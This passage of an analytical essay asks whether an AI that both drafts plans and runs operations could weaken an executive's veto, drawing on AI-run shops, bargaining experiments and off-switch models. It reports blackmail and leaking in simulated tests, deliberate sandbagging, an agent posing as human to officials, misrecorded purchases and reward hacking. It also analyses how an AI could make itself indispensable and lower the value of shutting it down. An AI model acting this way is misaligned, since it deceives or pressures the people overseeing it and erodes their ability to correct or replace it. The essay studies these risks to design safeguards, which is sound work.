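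A larger example is the United States federal government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025, which began after most Senate Democrats refused to support a Republican bill to continue funding. Republicans controlled which bills came to a vote, but they needed some Democratic votes in the Senate. Federal law determined much of what had to stop, and the administration had discretion over the rest. It found money to pay the troops but froze or cancelled billions of dollars for projects, many of them in states led by Democrats, and sent layoff notices to about 4,000 federal workers.

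President Trump said before the shutdown that it would let him do things that were irreversible and bad for the Democrats, so at least one person on the proposing side saw the fallback as a weapon. It is much less clear whether it worked, because no comparison isolates the effect of the administration's choices. Eight members of the Democratic caucus eventually voted for a bill without the health insurance subsidies their party had demanded. But they were also responding to delayed flights, interrupted food aid and unpaid workers, and the final deal reversed the layoffs made during the shutdown.

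An AI running a company has some of the same discretion over what stops after a refusal, though it probably wouldn't announce which side it meant to hurt. The political case also had many approvers, courts that could block some of the cuts, and voters who could blame the setter. An executive may have none of these protections, although she may be able to replace a supplier more easily than Congress could replace a president.

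Critics have long accused government agencies of responding to budget cuts by closing whatever the public will miss most. Americans call this the Washington Monument syndrome. In 1969 George Hartzog, the director of the National Park Service, responded to a cut by closing popular sites, including the monument, two days a week. After the public complained, Congress restored the money. The closures are documented, but the motive is harder to establish. An agency may close popular sites because they are expensive to staff, or because cutting less visible work could cause worse problems later.

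The incentive follows from the earlier calculation for a loss of quality. Suppose the fallback is 40, and refusing a plan means that one of two services must stop. Stopping either saves the same amount. If the executive expects to lose an internal library, which is as bad for her as 1 point of distance, she approves plans up to 41. If she expects to lose the customer phone line, which is as bad as 15 points, she approves plans up to 55. The threat to close the phone line is less credible if the AI's vendor loses money when customers cannot get through.

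Managers can also gain leverage by making themselves hard to replace. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, in *Management Entrenchment* (1989), model managers who favour investments worth more under their own control than under anyone else's. Such investments let them obtain higher pay and more freedom to set the company's strategy. A manager who knows railways, for example, might put too much of the company's money into railways.

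This could happen without any decline in current operations. Suppose that refusing a plan would leave expansion at 0 under the AI, but that the executive could switch to another operator who would keep it at 40. If switching is as bad for her as 10 points of distance, she approves nothing above 50. If the AI has built systems that only it can run well, switching might be as bad as 30 points, and she would approve 70. Shleifer and Vishny explain in theory why managers would make themselves hard to replace, but they don't measure how often managers do it. A manager whose company is full of projects that only he can run may have chosen them to entrench himself, or because he was good at that kind of work.

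## Do AI systems already draft the plans and run the operations, and would they exploit it?

By late 2026, AI systems were both planning and running a handful of small experimental businesses. No established company appears to have said publicly that a single AI writes its strategy and runs its operations. Evidence on whether an AI would exploit this dual role is indirect. Evaluators have caught models overstepping their authority, but nobody seems to have tested whether a model would let operations get worse to win approval for a plan.

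### Shops and a café under AI management

In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic put a version of its model Claude in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office, using equipment built by Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses. Claude lost money at first, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks became rare in a second phase, which had newer models, better software and extra machines in New York and London.

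The AI in that phase researched suppliers and set prices, but it had no means of payment, so a person had to agree before it bought anything. That person was in the executive's position on a small scale, because if they refused an order, the shop carried on with the stock the AI had already arranged. The stakes were too low to give the AI much leverage, since an employee who disliked the selection could buy a snack elsewhere.

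Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager, a second AI agent with the title of chief executive, which set sales targets and ruled on financial requests. It turned down more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both give up all the revenue from a sale rather than part of it. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of this manager. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, and an employee had to point out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

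Andon Labs went further in April 2026 with Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Its AI agent, Luna, has authority over stock, prices, opening hours, supplier contracts and hiring, according to *What happens when AI runs a store*, an article in the newsletter Sources. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna agreed that it was the de facto chief executive and mentioned a board of advisers at Andon Labs. Human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Andon Labs legally employs them and guarantees their pay.

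In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder. A visitor in September found the shop without customers and losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

A café in Stockholm has done no better. Its AI agent, Mona, hires the baristas, deals with the authorities and orders supplies. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported in May that the café had taken in more than $5,700 in its first weeks but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of that budget had gone on setting up. By November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). On many days the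 fees for running the AI model matched or exceeded the takings.

Some of the mistakes were basic. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

Luna and Mona make plans and carry them out, but neither has to submit those plans to an executive who can only approve or reject them. Andon Labs delegated the decisions and, as the owner, can presumably take them back. The trials therefore don't test whether a veto works. They suggest that current systems can hold both roles for months, and that poor results don't necessarily get them removed. In the setter model, k would be low because bad operations do these agents very little harm. A commercial owner would be less patient with poor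 results than a company running an experiment.

Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson is more optimistic in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. He says humans could hardly run a vending machine better than AI, and estimates that a company like Walmart is about two years from the same point. He concedes that the agents do worse as an operation becomes more complex. His company sells this kind of work, and the later reports from the shop and the café give little support to his timetable.

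### How much work larger companies have handed over

The known examples from larger companies involve narrower tasks. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) mentions Walmart's use of AI chatbots to negotiate prices and terms with suppliers, a bot that haggles with customers of the clothing retailer ASOS, and another that bargains on Xianyu, a Chinese online second-hand market.

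An agent that negotiates with suppliers affects what an executive falls back on after refusing a plan, because the contracts it agreed to stay in force. But nothing in these examples suggests that the same agent also writes the plan.

A company could still end up with an AI-run status quo without deciding to. Its finance department might use a model to draft the annual plan while its logistics department used the same model, under another product name, to place orders. No single agent would do both jobs, but a model that favoured growth in one department would probably favour it in the other, much as Anthropic's shopkeeper and its manager shared their weaknesses. Operations could then drift towards growth without any coordination between the two agents. Deliberately worsening the fallback would be harder, because the agent placing the orders would need information about the plan and a goal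 that depended on whether it passed.

### What evaluators have seen models do

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, where each model could read and send email on its own. In some scenarios the company planned to replace the model, and in others the company's new direction conflicted with the model's assigned goal. Models from every developer sometimes responded by blackmailing an executive or leaking confidential documents. Instructing the models not to do this made it less common but did not stop it. Anthropic had designed the scenarios to leave few harmless options, and it knew of no such case in real use.

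These results make it harder to assume that a capable model will respect a boundary just because someone has set one. They are less informative about the executive's problem, since an AI that runs operations can change the fallback without crossing any boundary. An operator is entitled to let a lease lapse or leave a repair for the next plan, so a model could do both and still pass every test of whether it stays in scope.

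Misreporting affects the executive's decision more directly. Before a conference in June, Andon Labs had an agent called Vendo buy supplies for the guests while about 25 journalists at Fortune sent it requests. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they were not, then ordered everything the night before. Overload seems enough to explain the errors. But an executive who relied on those records would have thought operations were in better shape than they were, and would have been more willing to refuse a plan.

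Vendo also declined when a journalist asked it to shut itself down and return control to a human. On its own, this is weak evidence that an AI would resist giving up control, because the journalists were trying to trick it and it had also turned down a forged letter on hotel notepaper. An owner would want an agent to ignore a stranger's order to stop, but an executive needs to know whether it would obey the same order from her.

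Mona came closer to manipulating an approver. While seeking permits for the café, it sometimes posed as a human employee because it judged that this would give its requests a better chance, according to the Czech e15 article *Netradiční kavárna, kterou řídí umělá inteligence*. It apologised when someone objected. It had been told to run the café at a profit, and misleading the officials served that goal. Mona misled them about the applicant and didn't change the consequences of a refusal, but an AI that will misdescribe itself to get a permit might also misdescribe a fallback.

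Deliberate underperformance is the closest behaviour to neglecting operations on purpose. Apollo Research, a British organisation that evaluates AI models, tested for it in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). The researchers let models find documents saying that developers would remove the models' arithmetic skills if they scored high on an arithmetic test. Several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then gave wrong answers to questions they could have got right. So a model can accept a worse result now for the sake of a later one. But the researchers made the advantage obvious, the models are now old, and a wrong answer in a test harms nobody, whereas an operator that let deliveries slip would harm the people it worked for.

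Some evidence suggests that an AI system wouldn't exploit this position. Anthropic suspects that many of its AI shopkeeper's problems came from training to be helpful, which led it to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. A system that gives in to customers so easily doesn't look like a tough bargainer. If it leaned towards whatever the executive asked for, its ideal point would be close to hers and its control of the fallback would hardly matter. But it might lean just as easily towards someone else. One employee persuaded the shopkeeper, without evidence, that a large group of colleagues had voted for a particular name for the new manager, and it ended up announcing that a member of staff was the company's real chief executive. A persuasive supplier or an ambitious division head could similarly bias the plans in a way that nobody trained into the system.

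### Does an AI need a motive?

A natural objection is that exploitation requires a motive. A human manager who neglects a bridge to get it replaced with a bigger one wants the bigger bridge. A language model, on this view, has no stake in the size of a company. It writes a plan when asked and places orders when stock runs low, and nothing connects the two tasks.

The objection is strong against the idea that an AI would deliberately worsen the fallback as a threat. To do that, an AI would have to recognise that approval depends on the fallback and prefer a larger plan strongly enough to let operations suffer for it. Nothing in the trials suggests that Luna or Mona did this. Their operations were poor, but mistakes such as buying eggs with no way to cook them were evidently not part of a subtle plan.

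Drift requires only that the AI optimise for a measure the executive does not share. The Vietnamese news site Kenh14 describes an example from the café in *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026). In the summer, Mona noticed that the café was throwing away unsold pastries. To eliminate the waste, it stopped ordering any pastries or fresh food and kept only a wrapped chocolate ball that lasts a long time at room temperature. Waste fell, but office workers and families who came in at lunchtime found nothing to eat and left. The display case was still empty in November, although Andon Labs had by then moved Mona from Google's Gemini to a newer model from OpenAI.

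This account rests largely on what one barista told a visitor, and the café probably had other reasons for its poor sales. Still, nobody had told Mona to prioritize reducing waste over serving customers. Its overall goal, profit, was the same as the owner's. It departed from that goal because it pursued one easily measured part of it, and a company with hundreds of indicators offers many more chances to do so.

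A slight bias toward growth is enough to move spending far from the executive's ideal if the AI makes many small decisions. Suppose one routine choice each month moves expansion's share of cash flow up or down by one percentage point. If the AI chooses growth three times in four, the share rises by half a point a month on average. It would take nearly seven years to go from the executive's ideal of 40% to 80%. With four such choices a month, it would take 20 months. An auditor who checked any single decision would find it reasonable, and a quarter of the decisions would reduce expansion's share.

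The contrast between deliberate worsening and innocent drift also leaves out accidents. The highest plan the executive will accept depends on how bad the fallback is, not on why it is bad. Suppose an AI with no strategy proposes 60 every year because its training data are full of ambitious plans. With a fallback of 30, she accepts nothing above 50, so she refuses the plan. If the AI's careless ordering has lowered the fallback to 10, she accepts anything up to 70, so the AI's poor work as an operator gets the same plan accepted. An AI that always proposed 40 would not harm her in this way.

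Training could turn such accidents into consistent behavior. Suppose a vendor trains its system by rewarding it whenever a client approves a plan. Large plans pass more often after operations have deteriorated, so the reward would tend to follow neglect, and training could reinforce the neglect along with the plan. The resulting system would behave as if it were making a threat, even though it might have no internal representation of one. This is conjecture, and no one has observed it in a planning system.

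A much simpler system has pursued a high score at the expense of the task it was meant to do. OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. On average it scored higher than human players, although its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished the race. Whether the agent had a motive depends partly on how the word is defined.

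### An experiment that would separate strategy from error

No published study appears to test whether a model will make the fallback worse to get its plan approved. In the language-model bargaining paper discussed earlier, the rules of the game fixed the fallback. A useful test would have to let the model change the fallback and distinguish strategy from mistakes, such as filling the café's storeroom with canned tomatoes.

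One way to do this is to have a model run a simulated company for a year and submit an expansion plan every quarter. The approver can be a simple program with an ideal of 40. Before each vote, the experimenters copy the simulation, refuse the plan in the copy, and let the copy keep running. They record how much quality the company loses from the refusal, in the same units as distance from 40. This loss is L in the earlier formula.

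The experimenters tell some models to favour growth and others to aim for the approver's ideal. They also vary the approval rule, which they explain to the model. Under one rule, the approver accepts any plan at least as good for it as the fallback. Under the other, it accepts any plan up to 50, whatever the fallback is. Only a model that favours growth and faces the first rule has a reason to make the fallback worse for the approver. The figures below are invented to illustrate a positive result.

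| Instruction to the model | Quality lost after a refusal, if the approver compares the plan with the fallback | Quality lost after a refusal, if the approver accepts anything up to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Favour growth | 11 | 5 |
| Aim for the approver's ideal | 5 | 4 |

Poor management could explain losses of 4 or 5 points, which occur even where the model gains nothing from them. The approval rule makes a difference of 6 points among models that favour growth and 1 point among the others. Subtracting the second figure from the first would give an estimate of 5 points for strategic worsening. If results typically varied by 10 points from run to run, about 125 runs of each of the four kinds would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

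A third group of models, with no instruction about growth, would be the most informative. If the gap appeared there too, the motive would have come from training. The experimenters could also count the repairs that a model had authority to make but put into a plan instead. They could also deduct points from the model's score for poor operations, which raises k, so the gap should close as the deduction increases.

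Researchers would have to record the share of cash flow going to expansion separately, because it measures drift. Drift should appear under either approval rule if the model's routine decisions favour growth. Finding no worsening would be less conclusive than finding some, because a model might recognise the test and behave better than it would in a real company.

### Do people refuse a machine as readily as a person?

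The executive can hold out for a share of the joint gain only if she is willing to refuse a low offer at some loss to herself. People often do this when another person makes the offer, but she might feel differently about an offer from a machine.

Fu and colleagues had 78 participants in Osaka bargain over 100 points, some with each other and some with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. One side made an offer. If the other refused, it could make a counteroffer, and the first side could then make one last proposal. For the player who received the opening offer, each refusal cut the value of any later agreement to 40 per cent of what it had been.

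Participants accepted 85.3 per cent of opening offers below an even split when a person made them, and 86.0 per cent when the AI did. The AI almost always offered 40 points, and participants could not gain by refusing, because even all 100 points would have been worth only 40 after the delay. They still refused 18 of the AI's 129 unequal offers. At least in this game, people were about as willing to lose money by rejecting an AI's offer as a person's.

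Acceptance of unequal offers rose to 97.6 per cent when a participant's pay could come from what an AI had earned against somebody else. Refusing the AI's offer could then reduce another participant's pay. An executive is usually in a similar position, because the gains from an AI's plan go to shareholders, the vendor and perhaps people the company would hire. She may therefore find the plan harder to refuse than an offer from an AI whose earnings went to no other person.

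The difference is large, but its explanation is uncertain. Fu and colleagues told participants that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, but didn't spell out that their decisions could affect someone else's pay. Some may have accepted because they misunderstood how they would be paid. Each group had only 26 members, who made several decisions each, so the 129 responses are not all independent. And because the AI almost always offered 40, the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a much worse offer.

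That steady offer of 40 counts in the AI's favour. A proposer who cared only about points, and expected the same of everyone else, would have offered 16. If a drafting AI were as generous and left the executive 40 per cent of the joint gain, a fallback of 20 would lead to a plan for 44 rather than the 60 the setter model predicts. But GPT-5.4 was playing a short game and had no client to serve, and a system with a growth target might offer less.

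Earlier experiments had mixed results on how people treat machine proposers. Fu and colleagues cite Ozkes and colleagues (2024), who found little overall difference between human and algorithmic opponents in single-offer games. In a repeated game, Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found that people rejected disadvantageous offers more often when they came from an AI. An executive who reacted this way would get better plans from an AI than from a human manager with the same fallback.

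Two other studies in their review are less encouraging for her. Shen and Jin (2024) found that consumers adjusted their counteroffers less when bargaining with an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. Someone who believes that would also be inclined to trust an AI's forecast of what a refusal would bring. Chen and Huang (2026) had people playing retailers negotiate with language models playing suppliers. The results were mostly similar to bargaining between humans, but the models obtained higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. The executive similarly bears the risk of a refusal, and an approval form that allows only yes or no is even more restrictive than structured offers.

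People often overrule an AI's suggestions when they have an easy alternative. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three with different kinds of AI help. An "Advisor" suggested trades that the participant could accept, change or ignore, while a "Delegate" traded on the participant's behalf. Participants preferred the Advisor to the Delegate by 44 to 19 per cent, and they often changed or ignored its suggestions. Doing so tended to make their proposals worse, and groups gained significantly only when they had access to the Delegate.

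The AI in that experiment was working for the participants, so overriding it was often a mistake. An executive would have better reason to intervene if a plan departed from her wishes. But the participants could replace a suggestion they disliked with their own trade, whereas an executive with only a veto is left with the fallback until the AI proposes something else.

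## Can the executive fall back on operations the AI does not run?

An executive depends less on the AI's operations if human staff or another contractor could take them over at a tolerable cost. She can then refuse a plan and either leave operations with the AI or hand them over, so her fallback is the better of those two options.

### How an outside option limits the AI

Suppose that human staff would put 35 per cent of cash flow into expansion, 5 points below the executive's ideal of 40. Suppose also that the recruitment, disruption and early mistakes involved in switching to them are as bad for her as a plan 10 points from her ideal. Taking operations away from the AI would then be as bad for her as a plan 15 points from her ideal. She refuses any plan worse than that, so the AI can get at most 55 per cent, however bad it makes its own fallback.

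If the switching cost rises to 25, the total loss is 30 and the AI can obtain 70. Let h be the share that goes into expansion under human operators and c the switching cost. As before, L is the loss of quality after a refusal. For any AI-run fallback q up to the AI's ideal point, the outcome is

$$x^*=\min\big(a,\;v+\min(|q-v|+L,\;|h-v|+c)\big)$$

| Switching cost | Total loss from switching | Most the AI can obtain | Least the veto saves her |
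|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 | 35 |
| 10 | 15 | 55 | 25 |
| 25 | 30 | 70 | 10 |
| 35 | 40 | 80 | 0 |

The executive benefits from having this option even though she doesn't use it. An AI that knows her costs proposes 55, and she approves. Because the human staff never take over, they may look like an unnecessary expense to an accountant.

An alternative also gives the AI less reason to move the operations that the executive falls back on when she refuses a plan. When those operations suit her perfectly, at 40, the AI could gain 40 points by moving them if she had no alternative, but only 15 if her alternative limits it to 55. Raising the switching cost does not by itself help the AI. As long as a refusal leaves operations at 40, she approves only a plan at 40, even if she could never replace the AI. An AI that entrenches itself, as managers sometimes do, therefore benefits only if its operations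 also get worse for her.

The same limit applies to drift. If expansion drifts to 60, the executive is 20 points from her ideal and would do better to switch, at a loss of 15. The AI therefore has to stop the drift at 55 to keep the work. If switching meant a loss of 25, the AI could let expansion drift to 70.

This assumes that she notices the drift and that the human operators would bring expansion to 35. But they might inherit long leases and supply contracts that the AI signed. If these kept expansion at 60, she would lose 20 points for distance plus the original 10 by switching, and the AI could again obtain 70. The AI's routine decisions can therefore worsen her outside option even if her human staff are as good as ever.

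How far ahead she looks also matters, because the switch disrupts operations once but she may live with a bad plan for years. Suppose the disruption is as bad as 40 points of distance for one year. Spread over four years, that is 10 points a year, and the AI can obtain 55. If her bonus depends on this year's results, she counts all 40 points at once and approves a plan for 80.

A second AI operator could serve as an outside option, but it may have its own bias. If it would let expansion drift to 60 and switching cost 10, the current AI could obtain 70. Two vendors may also depend on the same equipment. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that services from all three companies failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. SpaceX reported an outage at its Memphis data centre, which had affected xAI's Grok, and Anthropic rents computing capacity from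 SpaceX. The cause of OpenAI's trouble was less clear. The companies fixed the problems within a few hours, too soon to matter for an annual plan, but a longer failure could disable both an operator and its replacement.

### What makes switching expensive

An automation decision is easiest to reverse before the staff leave. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to sort incoming calls. It reversed the decision in August and admitted an error, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* reports that after a three-week review the bank decided to keep the roles or offer staff redeployment or voluntary exit.

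The bank claimed that the bot was reducing call volumes. The Finance Sector Union maintains in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* that volumes were rising and that managers had to offer overtime and put team leaders on the phones. The union was in a formal dispute with the bank, so its account is partisan. But the bank conceded that its first assessment was wrong, and it could act on this within weeks because the people who knew the work were still available.

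Rebuilding expertise took Ford much longer. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Ford brought in 350 veteran engineers over three years to train junior staff and reprogram AI tools that were working poorly. Some had worked for Ford before, and others came from suppliers. A Ford statement in Motor1 also mentions internal promotions, so Ford did not have to recruit all of them from outside. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had paid too little attention to the experience of its most knowledgeable engineers.

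Ford still uses an AI vision system with more than 1,000 cameras across 33 plants, and credits the combination of AI and experienced engineers for its better quality. Recalls were costing it $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, but the account doesn't show how much of that resulted from relying on AI. The case is better evidence that a company may need years to replace what its experienced people knew after letting them go. An executive who refuses a plan in October has to rely on whatever fallback exists in November.

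Contracts can make switching expensive even for companies with plenty of staff. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, collects data on the work they outsource. Its *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reports that banks found it difficult or impossible to replace the supplier for 82 per cent of the critical functions they had outsourced to external providers at the end of 2023. Bringing the work back in-house would have been difficult or impossible for 95 per cent. Both options were therefore difficult or impossible for about 78 per cent of these functions. The figures cover every kind of outsourcing, from cloud computing to cash management, and are not specific to AI, but they show that well-resourced and closely supervised companies can get into this position through ordinary purchasing decisions.

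New operators also need to understand what they are taking over. Programmers speak of "comprehension debt" when AI has written so much code that no engineer fully understands the system. Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* discusses it in connection with a Microsoft outage that lasted more than 14 hours, although Microsoft has not blamed AI-written code. An AI operator could create a similar problem with prices, stock rules and supplier agreements. Staff might have access to every record and still not know why the company orders twice as much packaging in March.

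### Do people lose the skills they would need?

The best-known recent evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly measured whether doctors got worse at working without such help.

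Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

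The study was observational, so a change in the mix of patients, a seasonal effect or some other trend could explain part of the drop.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI and 27.2 per cent after its removal, a difference well within chance. Three of the six improved and three got worse. Inexperienced doctors found such polyps more often while they had AI, but their results after its removal did not differ significantly from their results before it.

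Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. So skill may dip while people rely on AI and recover once they stop. But the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The trial was also not randomised, and some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase.

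If the dip is temporary, switching will hurt the executive most in the first weeks after people take over from the AI, just when customers and directors are judging whether she was right to refuse. Neither study shows what happens when people stop doing a job altogether. The doctors kept handling the instrument and making the decisions throughout, which is more practice than a former logistics manager gets when an AI places every order.

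### How Norsk Hydro worked without its computers

On 19 March 2019, a cyberattack affected the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro worldwide. The company isolated its plants and went back to manual procedures where it could. It had no time to prepare, so the attack tested how well a large industrial company could manage without systems it normally depended on.

Hydro reports that four of its five business areas produced close to normal volumes, although with labour-intensive workarounds. Insurance Journal's *Norsk Hydro Unit Begins Operating at 50% of Capacity After Cyber Attack* (2019) mentions that the smelters in Norway ran partly by hand. The fifth business area, Extruded Solutions, which turns aluminium into components for carmakers and builders, had to shut plants. It was back to about half its normal capacity within two or three days, and most of its units had reached 70 to 80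 per cent a week after the attack, according to a timeline by BTW Media. Hydro estimated the total cost at around 800 million Norwegian kroner.

This is encouraging for an executive, because a company whose workers still know the manual procedures can restore much of its output in days. It also suggests that a single estimate of how hard it would be to switch the whole company away from the AI can be misleading. She might be able to take over four divisions easily but be unable to run the fifth, where the AI would then have most of its leverage.

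However, Hydro lost its computers but kept the people who made its decisions. Managers still knew which customers to serve first and which suppliers to call. Hydro also needed the workarounds only until it could rebuild its machines from backups, and staff will put up with paper orders and long shifts more readily when they expect them to end. A company that had for several years let an AI decide what to produce would also have to recover that judgement, and it might have to manage without the AI permanently.

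### Is switching the AI off a usable fallback?

The simplest way to remove an AI operator is to switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when an AI would allow this. In their model, a robot is considering an action but is unsure how much a human would value it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait so that the human can switch it off. Its only goal is to benefit her. The action is worth U to her, and switching the robot off is worth 0.

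A rational human lets the robot proceed whenever U is at least 0. Waiting is therefore never worse for the robot than its other two choices, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. The human's decision gives it information about what she wants.

Setting the value of switching off to 0 is harmless in this game, because only the difference between U and that value matters and the robot can't change that value. But an AI that runs operations can. Call the value z, so the human lets the robot proceed whenever U is at least z. Suppose U is equally likely to be 20 or −20. If z is 0, she stops the bad action and the average result is 10. If her company has come to depend on the robot so heavily that z is −30, she allows both actions and the average result is 0. The switch still works, but she has no reason to use it because even the bad action is better than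 switching off.

A robot that shared her goals would try to prevent this, since the second situation would be 10 points worse for it too. If it waits, the result is the larger of U and z, which can only improve as z rises. An AI whose goal is to put 80 per cent of cash flow into expansion has the opposite incentive. Its preferred plan is worth −40 to the executive, while switching it off is worth −15 if human staff are ready to take over. If the AI's conduct lowers the value of switching it off to −45, she will leave it on and approve the 80 per cent plan.

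*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that even an AI with exactly the human's goals can have reason to avoid being switched off when each side sees only part of the situation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that a robot may do better to bypass a human who makes mistakes. For example, a driverless car carrying a toddler should not offer the child an off switch. An AI that was very confident in its plans might similarly conclude that it should bypass an executive who often refused them.

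Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control* that an AI could obey every instruction to shut down and still avoid shutdown "by making itself indispensable". They therefore require that the AI shut down when told to, that it ensure the human asks for shutdown whenever letting it continue would be worse for her, and that it be "cautious". A cautious AI acts so that shutting it down would leave the human, on average, no worse off than some neutral level.

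In the running example, the company could set the neutral level at 15 points from the executive's ideal. An AI that met all three requirements could then obtain no more than 55, the same limit as with human staff and a switching cost of 10. But the requirements guarantee only that she does no worse than the neutral level. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an AI could meet the requirements and still manipulate people in other ways, as long as it also did enough good. Their example is an AI that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power.

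### Legal duties to stop and to leave

European law has separate rules for stopping an AI system and for leaving a technology supplier. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The duties for high-risk systems were postponed this year and will apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

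Under the EU AI Act, an AI that selects job applicants or allocates work to employees is generally high-risk, but an AI is not high-risk merely because it runs a company. Even where Article 14 applies, the business may be unable to keep operating after a safe halt. An ordering system that stops without corrupting its records may meet the requirement, but the company still needs someone to place the orders.

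The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025, comes closer to what the executive needs. Article 28(8), which Unified Compliance's *Establish, implement, and maintain an exit plan* quotes in part, requires these firms to have exit strategies for information technology services that support critical or important functions. The strategies must allow for a supplier's failure and for a deterioration in its service, which is much like a worsened fallback.

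The duty leaves gaps for the executive. It covers outside suppliers to financial firms, so it would not apply to an AI that a bank had built for itself, or to any AI at a manufacturer or retailer. A bank can also have a well-written exit strategy but no remaining staff who could carry it out. It is too early to say how much such strategies make switching easier, because the ECB's figures on hard-to-replace suppliers date from before the act applied.

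### Drills and spare capacity

An outside option has to be kept in working order, whereas a default fixed in advance may need little upkeep. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. The most direct way is to try it, for example by having human staff run one warehouse for a month while the AI stands by. The staff might find that a supplier accepts orders only through the AI's account, or that nobody remembers how to set the delivery schedule.

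The September outages gave some companies an unplanned drill of two or three hours. That is long enough to learn whether staff can answer the phones for a morning, but not whether they can choose next season's stock. Short drills tend to make human operations look too good, since staff can rely on stock and contracts that the AI arranged beforehand. If the AI had the date in advance, it could make the drill even easier by filling the warehouse. A first drill, though, may make human operations look worse than they would after some practice.

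A drill is most useful if the company fixes the problems it finds. Suppose the executive thinks the switching cost is equally likely to be 5 or 25. Without a drill, she approves plans up to 60. If a drill tells both her and the AI the true cost, the AI can obtain 50 when the cost is 5 and 70 when it is 25, which still averages 60. But if the company then lowers the cost from 25 to 10, the AI can obtain only 55 in that case, and the average falls to 52.5.

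Keeping people in practice makes results somewhat worse for as long as it continues. Suppose human staff permanently run a tenth of operations, and their results are 20 points worse for the executive than the AI's would be. Across the company, she loses 2 points. If the practice keeps the switching cost at 10 when it would otherwise rise to 25, she gains 15 points with an AI that takes everything it can get, and nothing with an AI that shares her aims. On average, the practice is worthwhile if she thinks the chance that the AI takes everything it can get is above about 13 per cent.

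A smaller effort might achieve nothing. If the switching cost is 60, reducing it to 40 still lets the AI obtain 80, because the total loss from switching remains above 40 points. The executive gains leverage only once the switching cost falls below 35. A company that keeps two or three former planners on the payroll for reassurance could do so for years without changing any plan.

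## Which approval rules give the veto more force?

Besides keeping another operator ready, the executive can change the approval rule itself, most simply by deciding in advance what the company will do if she refuses a plan. Mylovanov (2008) proves in *Veto-based delegation* that a principal can get the best outcome available to her through a veto if she chooses this default herself and gives up almost all other control over the decision. He calls this the veto-power principle.

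Giving up control helps her because, in Mylovanov's model, the right decision depends on facts that only the agent knows. A good rule must therefore also get the agent to use those facts. The running example leaves this out, since the executive there knows that her ideal is 40.

### Why she should set a generous default

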